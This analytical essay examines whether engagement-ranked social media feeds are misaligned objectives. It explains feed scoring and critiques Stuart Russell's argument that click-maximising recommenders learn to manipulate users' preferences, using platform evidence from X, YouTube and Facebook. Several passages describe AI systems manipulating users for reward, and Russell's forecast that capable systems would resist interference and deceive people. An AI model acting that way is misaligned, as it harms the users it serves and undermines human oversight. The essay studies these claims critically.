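# Engagement-optimising recommender systems as misaligned objectives: the click-through argument and its critics

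## How a feed decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items (posts, videos, products) that each user of an online service sees. Recommender systems build the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and suggest films on Netflix and goods on Amazon. Most large social platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Engagement here means any score built from users' moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time.

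The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made engagement-optimising feeds a standard example of a machine that pursues the wrong objective. He argues that a feed built to maximise click-through rate (the fraction of displayed items that users click) learns to change its users, harming society. His argument contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The proxy claim is that maximising engagement selects content that serves users or the public badly, even if nobody's preferences change. The preference-change claim is that a system rewarded for engagement learns to alter its users so that they engage more. Both claims depend on what a feed computes and what it learns from.

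### From thousands of posts to one screen

No large platform can score every post for every user. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan estimates that a program that tried would run millions of times slower than the methods in use. A feed therefore uses a fast, rough step to gather candidates, then slower, more accurate models to score them.

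X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because it has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the route of a post through the 2025 release. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts, found using models of the user's interests. In the notes to its newer code, X (2026) describes how it finds the posts from other accounts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers lie closest to the user's. Other services start with more items and end with fewer. *Full Stage Learning to Rank* (2024) gives 10,000, 500, 50 and 6 as example sizes for four successive stages. *UniRec* (2026) uses test data from the logs of the Chinese short-video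 app Kuaishou, where a six-stage system cut 8,000 videos to 6.

Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each kind of action on each candidate. X lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, pausing over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. In Narayanan's summary, most major platforms base these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts in the past. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves responses to more than half a million of them. The predictions are still weak for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommendations on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems do better in aggregate, at identifying posts that many people, or a small niche, will respond to.

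The software then combines the probabilities into a single score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Other rules also affect what appears. On X, filters remove posts that the user has already seen or that contain words the user has muted, and another rule lowers the scores of posts by an author who would otherwise fill the feed. The last step mixes in advertisements.

The user's responses then become training data. Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works* quotes Twitter's description of a ranking network with about 48 million parameters that trains continuously on interactions with tweets. These data are biased because they cover only posts that the feed showed, and because people pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click partly reflects the ranking itself. Engineers have to separate that effect from real interest. If a user's tastes drift, for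 whatever reason, later rounds of training follow the drift.

### The score

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum over all the actions that the model forecasts:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X's published ranking formula is a weighted sum of engagement predictions. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full formula often has hundreds of further terms.

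Suppose the model gives post A a 0.10 probability of a click and a 0.01 probability of a reply, and gives post B a 0.06 probability of a click and a 0.03 probability of a reply. The weight of a click is fixed at 1.

| | Click probability | Reply probability | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

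Post A ranks first when the weights are equal, but a reply weight of 10 puts post B well ahead. The two posts tie at 0.12 when the reply weight is 2, and B leads at any higher weight. Only the reply weight changes between these cases, while the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

Weights can be negative too, and X applies negative ones to blocking, muting and reporting. Even a very rare action can decide the ranking if its weight is large enough. Suppose the user also has a 0.002 probability of reporting post B, and a report weighs −100. B's score then falls by 0.20 to 0.16, which puts it behind A again.

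In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rightly distinguish the probabilities, which are a forecast, from the weights, which are a judgment by the platform. More data will improve the forecast, but it will not settle whether a reply should count for one click or ten until somebody has decided what the feed is for. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Platforms change these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes, and they do not always publish them, so an outsider can often read the formula without knowing the numbers that go into it. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where X's live code depends on models, lists or settings that the 2025 release leaves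 out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

A platform chooses to add the terms up, just as it chooses their weights. In a sum, enough predicted likes can make up for any shortage of predicted replies. Li and Gao argue that this favours low-credibility sources. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets from low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility sources, when total engagement was the same. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it on simulated users. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. A rule that marked a tweet down unless its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold did narrow the gap. These results come from a simulation that counts every reply as a thoughtful response, which may not be true of replies to political tweets.

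The choice of goal shapes a feed in ways its designers may not have intended. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, reports on a review of patents, papers and leaked documents from five platforms. She observes that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, whether good or bad. A platform that maximises viewing time therefore tends to recommend milder material than one that maximises comments and shares.

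### Why platforms use engagement

Platform owners want revenue and satisfied users who come back, but neither goal is much help to software that has to pick a post for one person at one moment. Narayanan argues that engagement is appealing because nobody has a good way to trace the long-run effect of a single recommendation, whereas every post in the feed yields a record of whether and how the user responded.

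Surveys yield far less information than engagement data. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already asked users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict the answers. But these questions reach only a small fraction of users, and at one platform the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Overall satisfaction with the service is even harder to use, because most ranking changes affect it too little for an experiment to detect.

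Engagement tracks at least one of the distant goals. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. The comparison group saw feeds ranked by the complete formula, including its terms for quality, so these experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from the engagement predictions alone.

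The word "maximise" also needs some care. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a number:

- the goals of the whole company or a team, such as revenue or daily active users;
- results over six to twelve months, in comparison with a group of users who never received the new features;
- the test of one or two weeks that decides whether a feature launches;
- the ranking function itself, which contains terms such as the predicted probability of a click.

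Someone who says that a platform maximises clicks may be right about the ranking function and wrong about the company.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal that matters. Every workable target is a proxy, so this is not a flaw in itself, but problems start when a system optimises the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus, which he thinks almost certainly result from optimising click-through rate. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that an advertisement counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity. Click-through rate does not distinguish viewers who recoil from those who never notice the advertisement.

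An objective is misaligned when pursuing it leads away from what the affected people want or what is good for them. Click-through rate can be a fair guide to interest when nobody is optimising for it, but it can become a misaligned objective once a system optimises for it heavily. How far the same happens with engagement is an empirical question about each feed.

### Learning from the next click, or from all the later ones

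Engineers have several ways to train a feed on users' responses, and the methods differ in which rewards enter the calculation.

The simplest method is supervised prediction. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match past records, each of which lists a user, a post and what the user did. The feed then shows the posts that the model scores highest. The weakness of this method is that if the model scores a new post too low, the feed may never show it and collect the data that would correct the error.

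A contextual bandit deals with this by experimenting. In each round the system observes a context (the user, the time of day, the device), shows an item and receives a reward for that item only. A simple version might show the best-scoring post 95 times in 100 and a random one the other five times, giving up a few clicks to improve its estimates. Narayanan notes that platforms use contextual bandits to automate part of their product testing. The standard bandit calculation assumes that today's choice doesn't affect who arrives tomorrow or their frame of mind. It credits each choice only with its immediate reward, and later rounds matter only because the system can use its improved estimates in them.

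Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It trains a system to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, including reward that its earlier actions made possible. The usual quantity is the discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the present choice, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. Engineers set the discount factor γ, which determines how much later rewards count and is at least 0 and normally below 1. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

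Suppose that one post is expected to earn a reward of 1.0 now and nothing afterwards. The first part of a serial is expected to earn 0.8 now and another 0.5 at the next step, when the user returns for part two. If the discount factor γ is 0, the system shows the single post. If γ is 0.9, the serial is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the system shows the serial instead. It does so whenever γ is above 0.4.

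A myopic system picks each item only for the user's immediate response. Supervised prediction of the next response, contextual bandits, and reinforcement learning with the discount factor γ set to zero are all myopic. A long-horizon system maximises total engagement over many future steps, so a post's value includes its effect on the user's later behaviour.

Even when a ranking model is myopic and counts only the next click, the company can still choose between versions of it by whether users return. Platforms often try to find the weights that would maximise long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues call this a challenging statistical problem and say practitioners have no agreed method for solving it. Platforms also judge some features by experiments that run for months.

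## The click-through argument, premise by premise

Russell's best-known statement of the argument is a short passage in *Human Compatible* (2019). Murray quotes it in *Algorithms That Change Us*, starting with Russell's remark that the programs that choose content on social media "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Their designers, Russell writes, typically want them to maximise click-through. He thinks a program does this better if it acts "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it simply shows people things they like to click on. He argues that predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. So the program learns to modify its environment, "in this case, the user's mind", in order to increase its reward. Russell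 counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

### How the wording has changed

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, had made a similar but more cautious argument two years earlier. They modelled a feed as a reinforcement learner that estimates each user's mental state and acts to maximise the site's profit. With enough data and quick feedback, they argued, such a program "may" find ways of manipulating users that its operator did not intend and could not interpret. They had no example of a feed doing this, but pointed to a program that had learned to trap its opponent in a corner in an Atari boxing game. They suggested that a feed advertising energy drinks might similarly learn to disrupt students' sleep. Their argument concerned "the next generation" of feeds, which they thought could be built with existing technology.

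Russell's claim is about feeds that are already running, and he has stated it more strongly at some times than others since 2019. In *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, a *Guardian* interview from October 2021, Davis (2021) reported Russell's view that the algorithms brainwash users to make them more predictable, though "brainwashing" is the newspaper's paraphrase. Weeks later, in the first of his Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell was more tentative about one step, saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable", according to the New Statesman (2021).

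Russell made larger changes to the argument in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He said the feed turns the user into someone "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever it later sends, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also widened the objective, calling time spent on the platform "basically the same thing" as click-through. Asked whether algorithms were destroying society, he answered that nobody outside the companies knew, because the companies keep the data to themselves.

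Russell (2023) gave the most careful version of the argument in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommender systems learn to manipulate their users, and cited one paper, which he had written with Micah Carroll and two other colleagues. He appealed to "common sense" for the link between extreme views and predictability. He added that secrecy at the companies made it impossible to test the hypothesis in large experiments.

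Less than five months later, Russell (2023) left out the caveats in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, a shorter paper for another Senate meeting. He wrote that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", and referred readers to the July testimony for details. The evidence had hardly changed between July and December, so he probably left them out more because the document was shorter than because he had changed his mind. By February 2026 his emphasis had shifted to systems that might take control. In an AFP interview published in Lithuanian as lrytas.lt's *Ekspertas* (2026), he accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth by racing to build such systems.

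### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system maximises clicks.
2. Its training takes account of how each choice affects what users do later.
3. What people see in the feed changes what they want.
4. Some changed users yield more clicks than before (in Russell's version, those who have become more extreme and more predictable), and training finds this out.
5. The result harms users and society.

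The conclusion is that a simple system with a fixed, wrong objective has done large-scale harm that nobody intended.

The proxy claim depends only on the first and last premises. If insulting headlines attract more clicks than careful ones, a feed that maximises clicks will show more insults, and its readers may end up angrier and worse informed even if their tastes stay the same. Albanie and colleagues give a real case from the 2016 US presidential election. A group of companies found by trial and error that carefully targeted fake political stories brought in the most clicks, so they produced as many as they could. The publishers did the learning here, and their method would have made money even if no reader's preferences had changed.

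The preference-change claim needs all five premises, but the last one means something different here. The harm comes from how users have changed, whereas in the proxy claim it comes from the content they see. Evidence that a feed spreads falsehoods therefore supports the proxy claim but does little to show whether the feed has learned to change its users.

Russell argues in this paragraph that the program changes people's preferences. He considers the simpler account, that it shows people what they like to click on, and rejects it with the single word "Wrong". The proxy claim comes from his general thesis that machines with badly specified objectives do damage. A critic who disproved the preference-change claim would therefore refute the paragraph but not the case against engagement as a goal. Pointing to the amount of clickbait would not answer that critic.

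Russell also treats the five premises unevenly. He asserts the first outright, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, disputes it. He supports the third most directly in the 2022 interview, where he says that a person who receives hundreds of nudges a day will move "a long way" in beliefs, preferences and opinions. He gives the second the least attention, although the argument depends heavily on it. "Like any rational entity", he writes in the book, the algorithm learns to modify its surroundings to gain reward. But even a perfectly rational system has no reason to pursue a user's future clicks if it is myopic, and Russell's paragraph does not distinguish myopic systems from long-horizon ones.

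### Predictable users and profitable ones

Predictability cannot support Russell's argument in the way he intends, because somebody who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to a feed that maximises clicks. The table compares four invented users. The middle column gives the share of correct forecasts that the best possible model would make about posts drawn at random. The last column gives the number of clicks when the feed can choose which posts to show.

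| User | Correct forecasts | Clicks per 100 posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on nothing | 100% | 0 |
| Clicks on every post with a probability of one half | 50% | 50 |
| Clicks on one post in five, in no pattern | 80% | 20 |
| Clicks on one post in five, always the ones about football | 100% | 100, while the supply of football lasts |

The user who clicks on one post in five at random is easier to predict than the one who clicks on half of them at random, but yields fewer than half as many clicks. Predictability does matter between the last two rows. Both people click on a fifth of all posts, but the feed can find the fifth that the football fan clicks on and show only those. Russell is therefore partly right, since among users who click on the same share of posts, those whose clicks follow a pattern can yield more clicks. But the feed gains from a high probability of a click on the posts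 it has available, and predictability is only one way to achieve that. The fourth premise should be that changed users are easier to get clicks from. Russell came close to this with "susceptible" in 2022, but by 2023 he had gone back to "predictable".

With the premise repaired, the link to political extremism is weaker. A feed that could alter its users could increase clicks by creating any interest that easily and reliably produces them, and an insatiable interest in kittens would work as well as a political obsession. Russell's conclusion about polarisation follows only if extreme views produce especially many clicks or are especially easy to create. On this point he reports an impression ("tend to be", "seemed to be", "common sense suggests"). The question is empirical, and the answer could differ between a news feed and a feed of mostly dance videos.

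Users can also become more predictable even if no system has learned to make them so. In slides for a workshop on AI safety, Franklin (2022) points out that recommenders favour items that are already popular and learn only from items they have shown. Users therefore see a narrow selection and grow more alike. Franklin considers the resulting preference changes useful to the systems' owners but often unintended.

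### What "learns to" means

In April 2021, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated Russell's paragraph in a thread titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The original poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubted that existing ones did. They argued that changing people is hard, so the gain from doing it would be swamped by noise and by the far larger number of clicks that come from showing people what they already like.

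One participant could not see what it would mean for a current recommender model to radicalise anyone "intentionally", since training keeps whichever version scores best on its objective. If changing users improves the score, training can favour a model that changes them, whether or not the model has anything that counts as a goal. Biologists explain thorns in the same way. Thorny plants survived because animals left them alone, which required no planning by the plants.

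This settles the question of intention but leaves one about causes. Another participant asked whether the best explanation of why training produced this model involves the change in users. A thought experiment makes the question testable in principle. If extreme political posts did not make anybody's views more predictable, would training still produce a feed that shows just as many of them? The participant guessed that it would, because extreme posts also get clicks straight away. If that guess is right, Russell is wrong to say that the algorithm modifies minds "in order to" maximise its reward, even if every user does become more extreme.

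A view between the proxy claim and the preference-change claim is that preferences might shift as a side effect. A myopic feed might show extreme posts to get immediate clicks, some readers might grow more extreme as a result, and later training would follow their new tastes. Ozzie Gooen defended something like this in the thread. He thought that news organisations change what their audiences want, so a program that directs people to them contributes to the change. The thread's original poster objected that such effects take prolonged exposure, and that over so many recommendations the immediate clicks would count for much more than the change in the person.

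Which of these accounts is true matters to anyone who wants to repair the feed, even though the harm to users could be the same either way. If training exploits changes in users, making the system myopic removes its incentive to cause them. But if the changes are a by-product of whatever gets clicks today, a myopic system will keep producing them.

### Learning about something and coming to want it

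A user's later clicks can rise with no change in what the user wants. A keen chess player who discovers a chess channel through YouTube will probably watch its other videos too, but the player already wanted chess and just didn't know the channel existed. The opening post in the forum thread described a case of this kind, in which a system that counts future clicks has an incentive to introduce people to channels with many follow-up videos. The post's author took Russell to be claiming something stronger, that feeds change what people want even when their information stays the same. Both effects look the same in a record of clicks.

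Russell's definition of a preference makes the stronger claim harder to establish. In the World Economic Forum interview, he defines it as a person's ranking of all possible futures, most of which nobody could spell out. He adds that he doesn't know whether he would like durian. Someone who tries durian and loves it has discovered a preference they already had, and a feed that presents new music or a new hobby often helps people make the same kind of discovery. To show that a feed changed people's preferences, a researcher would need to find people who rank the same futures differently after using it and have not learned anything that would explain the difference.

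Many cases are hard to sort. Gooen asked which side of the line a division over abortion falls on. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 16-year-old whose feed is full of posts about marrying at 18 and having children by 20. The girl knows this isn't everybody's reality, but says the posts make it seem "like it's supposed to be". That is a belief about what is normal, and it could alter what she wants for herself. The sleepless student whom Albanie and colleagues imagine is different, because she buys the energy drink out of tiredness, and neither her information nor her values need have changed.

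A change in preferences is not always harmful. Russell says that just reading the *Financial Times* will change a person's preferences. People generally approve of how university and travel change someone, but disapprove of how a cult does. Russell places social media "right at the place where we don't know how to answer these questions". Asking users afterwards whether they approve of the change does not help much, because those whom a feed has made extreme believe they were deluded before. Asking them in advance is no better. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, discusses his question of whether a person who prefers A to B could ever have reason to choose to prefer B.

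The legal scholar Cass Sunstein avoids the problem by judging the method of influence. In the same Harvard Gazette article, he defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He would be grateful to an algorithm that told him about a new book on constitutional law, but he objects to one that exploits ignorance or a bias towards the short term. By this test, manipulation and preference change can each occur without the other. A feed that exploits people's existing weakness for cliffhangers, for instance, can manipulate them without changing their preferences. Russell writes as if manipulation and preference change were the same thing, but evidence of manipulation in Sunstein's sense would not establish Russell's third premise.

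### The example's place in Russell's wider case

Russell mainly criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and build a machine to pursue it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he reasons that nobody can list every goal and exception and weight them all correctly, so a machine that optimises a fixed objective will inevitably be misaligned. In the December 2023 statement he calls this the King Midas problem, after the legendary king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He gives recommender systems as an early example.

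Several of his other examples are imaginary, such as a machine that cures ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Feeds are useful to him because they exist and are simple. He argues that if "a few lines of code" can do so much damage, a really intelligent system could do far more. He expects such a system to resist interference and to deceive people when that serves its objective.

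This last step relies on the preference-change claim. Russell fears future machines that act on people to secure an objective, and feeds are a precedent for that only if they have already learned to do it. If the proxy claim alone is true, feeds are a very large instance of a familiar problem, since organisations pursued bad measures long before they had computers.

The example also raises a problem for Russell's own remedy. He wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before it used up the oxygen. But as he admitted in 2022, one way to satisfy people's preferences is "to change them so that they're already satisfied". He cannot simply forbid machines to influence preferences, because that would rule out newspapers too. So a better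 objective would not be enough unless someone could also say which changes in a person are acceptable, and Russell asks moral philosophers to help with that.

He has since found a similar fault in chatbots. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, he complains that their training rewards answers that users like, even false ones. The problem he describes there is a version of the proxy claim, because a system can flatter people without changing them first.

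### Fascism, the European Union and NATO

The paragraph in *Human Compatible* ends with much larger political claims. The consequences it lists include the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and, "potentially", the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell allows that the code had "a helping hand from some humans". These political claims are assertions, and each would need its own evidence.

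Researchers would first have to decide which parties and attitudes count as fascist. They would then need to show that support for them grew more among people with engagement-ranked feeds than among similar people without them, and that the difference was large enough to explain a substantial part of the rise. A rise that coincided with the spread of social media would prove little, since fascism took hold in Europe in the 1920s and 1930s, before social media existed.

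The social contract is too vague to measure directly, so a test would need to use things that surveys and records can track, such as trust in the courts or the willingness of losing parties to accept an election result. To attribute a decline in these measures to feeds, it would need to begin after feeds spread and be larger where people use them more, after accounting for other causes.

The remark about the EU and NATO is a forecast that depends on a longer chain of events. Feeds would have to change voters' opinions, and those opinions would have to decide a referendum or push a government into leaving. A close referendum can be decided by a few percentage points, so even a small average effect on opinion might be enough. But withdrawal from a military alliance usually involves parties, ministers and parliaments, any of which could stop it.

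In all these cases the "helping hand" needs separate treatment. Russell said in 2022 that people had "hijacked" the algorithms to create the polarisation that suited them. To measure the algorithms' contribution, a study would have to compare the effects of the same propaganda with and without ranking by engagement. Even a large difference would fit the proxy claim as well as the preference-change claim, unless evidence from training also showed that changed users had been worth more to the systems. In his 2023 testimony, Russell made a more modest prediction of "greater polarization in the user population".

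## Whether platforms maximise clicks, and whether correcting the measure answers the argument

The best-known challenge to Russell's first premise, that the system maximises clicks, came in an October 2019 debate on Yann LeCun's Facebook page. LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and Russell and others disputed this in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

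Most of the thread concerned an imaginary robot that disables people so it can keep fetching coffee. Feeds came up when another researcher asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do so "all the time" and gave click-through maximisation on social media as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. He took this to show that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface.

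Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had, in his view, dropped clicks because they were the wrong objective. He argued that the platform was not very clever but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that its engineers had still given it the wrong goal. He was glad they had managed to reset it, but assumed it was now optimising some other fixed objective, inside a company whose own fixed objective was profit.

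LeCun found the story "unremarkable" because societies also steer people with imperfect proxies, such as laws and contracts, and revise them when side effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell could agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a dangerous machine whose objective nobody could change.

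If LeCun was right about Facebook, Russell's paragraph in *Human Compatible* was already out of date for that company when it appeared. That would be a real error, but the argument can still hold if another measure of engagement replaces clicks. To answer the argument itself, LeCun would need to show that companies notice the harm their measures cause, that they act on it fairly soon even at some disadvantage to themselves, and that the new measure serves people better than the old one.

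Russell would also have to show that the measure Facebook dropped hurt people and that its replacements go wrong as well. Facebook's decision to drop it doesn't establish the harm, because clicks might have been bad for the company's business but harmless to its users. On the replacements, Russell offered only an assumption ("one has to assume"). YouTube and Facebook have both changed their measures often enough to test the two positions.

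### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate. Narayanan writes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this put clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, everywhere. YouTube then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Watch time is zero if a user ignores a video and one minute if the user clicks and leaves after a minute. The table applies both measures to three invented videos.

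| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes watched per click | Minutes watched per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid thumbnail with little behind it | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Lesson on mending a bicycle | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Long film about a conspiracy | 1 | 60 | 60 |

If a platform ranked a lurid video, a conspiracy film and a lesson on mending a bicycle puncture by clicks, the lurid video would come first. Ranking them by watch time would put it last, as YouTube wanted, but would place the conspiracy film above the lesson. Watch time favours whatever holds people longest, and a viewer who learns to mend a puncture in eight minutes has no reason to stay for sixty.

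According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that after the change, clicks fell in the short term but retention (how reliably users keep coming back) rose in the long term. This is the best example in support of LeCun's argument, because the company found a fault in its measure and kept more of its viewers by fixing it. It also shows that clicks had been a bad measure for YouTube's own purposes, so the company did not have to choose between its viewers and its business.

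In one later correction, YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Watch time over a few weeks was therefore a poor guide even to watch time over a few months.

YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on surveys or thumbs-up ratings, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. By 2019 the company had described a system that also predicted how viewers would answer a survey about each video and used those predictions in ranking. Such surveys had to be worded with some care, because people seldom choose anything below four on a five-point scale. The five options in one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", and four of them were favourable.

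YouTube still thought clickbait worth asking about in 2023, eleven years after the change. A survey that year on what was wrong with people's homepages listed "Too many 'clickbait' videos" as one of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reproduce the form but do not say how many people chose that answer.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall.

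The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, give the points for each action:

- a like earned 1 point;
- a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5;
- a significant comment, message or reshare, or a firm reply to an event, earned 30.

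Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In the feed itself, the formula applied similar weights to predicted probabilities, as in the weighted sums described earlier.

Before the multipliers, a significant comment was worth 30 points and a like was worth 1. The points did not distinguish a comment that consoled a grieving friend from one that insulted a stranger. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

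Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018, writing that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He was not neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed with him. They wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in several countries told the company similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

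The parties were estimating their own behaviour and had a motive to blame Facebook for it. A company spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is a fair reply to anyone who blames the formula for the divisions. But the documents support a narrower conclusion, that the formula rewarded posts that start arguments and that publishers and parties responded by producing more of them. This proxy claim holds even if no reader's political views changed.

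### Fifty million hours

Facebook has cited the same change as evidence of good faith. *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*, its rebuttal of a Netflix documentary, says the change cut time on the service by 50 million hours a day, and argues that a company that simply wanted people to use its services more would not do that. It adds that News Feed teams had no incentive to build features that increase time spent.

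Fifty million hours is about one minute a day for each of the nearly three billion users Facebook had by 2021. More importantly, time spent was not the company's main worry. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, as Hagey and Horwitz report, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. So Facebook lost some user time but gained on measures it was more worried about. Even if its statement about time spent is true, it doesn't show that its teams had stopped pursuing engagement.

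The change did less for the goal Zuckerberg had announced. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users of the new ranking with a group that had gone six months without it. It found no difference in general well-being. One test found a 0.5% rise in the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction, but in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. An internal memo reported one gain, which was that posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy and meant more to readers than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed this gain.

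Facebook then slowly revised its corrected measure. In April 2019 one of its data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on a term in the formula that promoted a post if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Reducing this term cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020.

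The team wanted to go further. After an April 2020 briefing, its leader, Anna Stepanov, told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a means to people's well-being, but now it would not launch a safety measure that reduced MSI by much.

Also in 2020, Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because provoking people is a reliable way to get comments. He quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said that the network deliberately posted divisive material to get them. He admits that nobody outside the company can confirm the effect without more internal documents. In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

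In October 2019, LeCun cited the preference for friends' posts as an example of a successful correction. By then, Facebook's staff had been warning about its side effects for about a year. Their memos became public only in 2021, so Russell could not have used them. His guess that the new objective would also turn out wrong was a good one, at least for political content.

### What the platforms optimise now

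X has published the most detail. Twitter released parts of its ranking code in 2023, and Elon Musk presented the release as an act of transparency and an invitation to volunteers to improve the code (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026 X released a new version, built around a neural network that its engineers had adapted from the Grok-1 language model, according to PPC Land. This release showed that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not by how much, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out. The version of 13 August 2026 included the weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release.

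| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by the ordinary button | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
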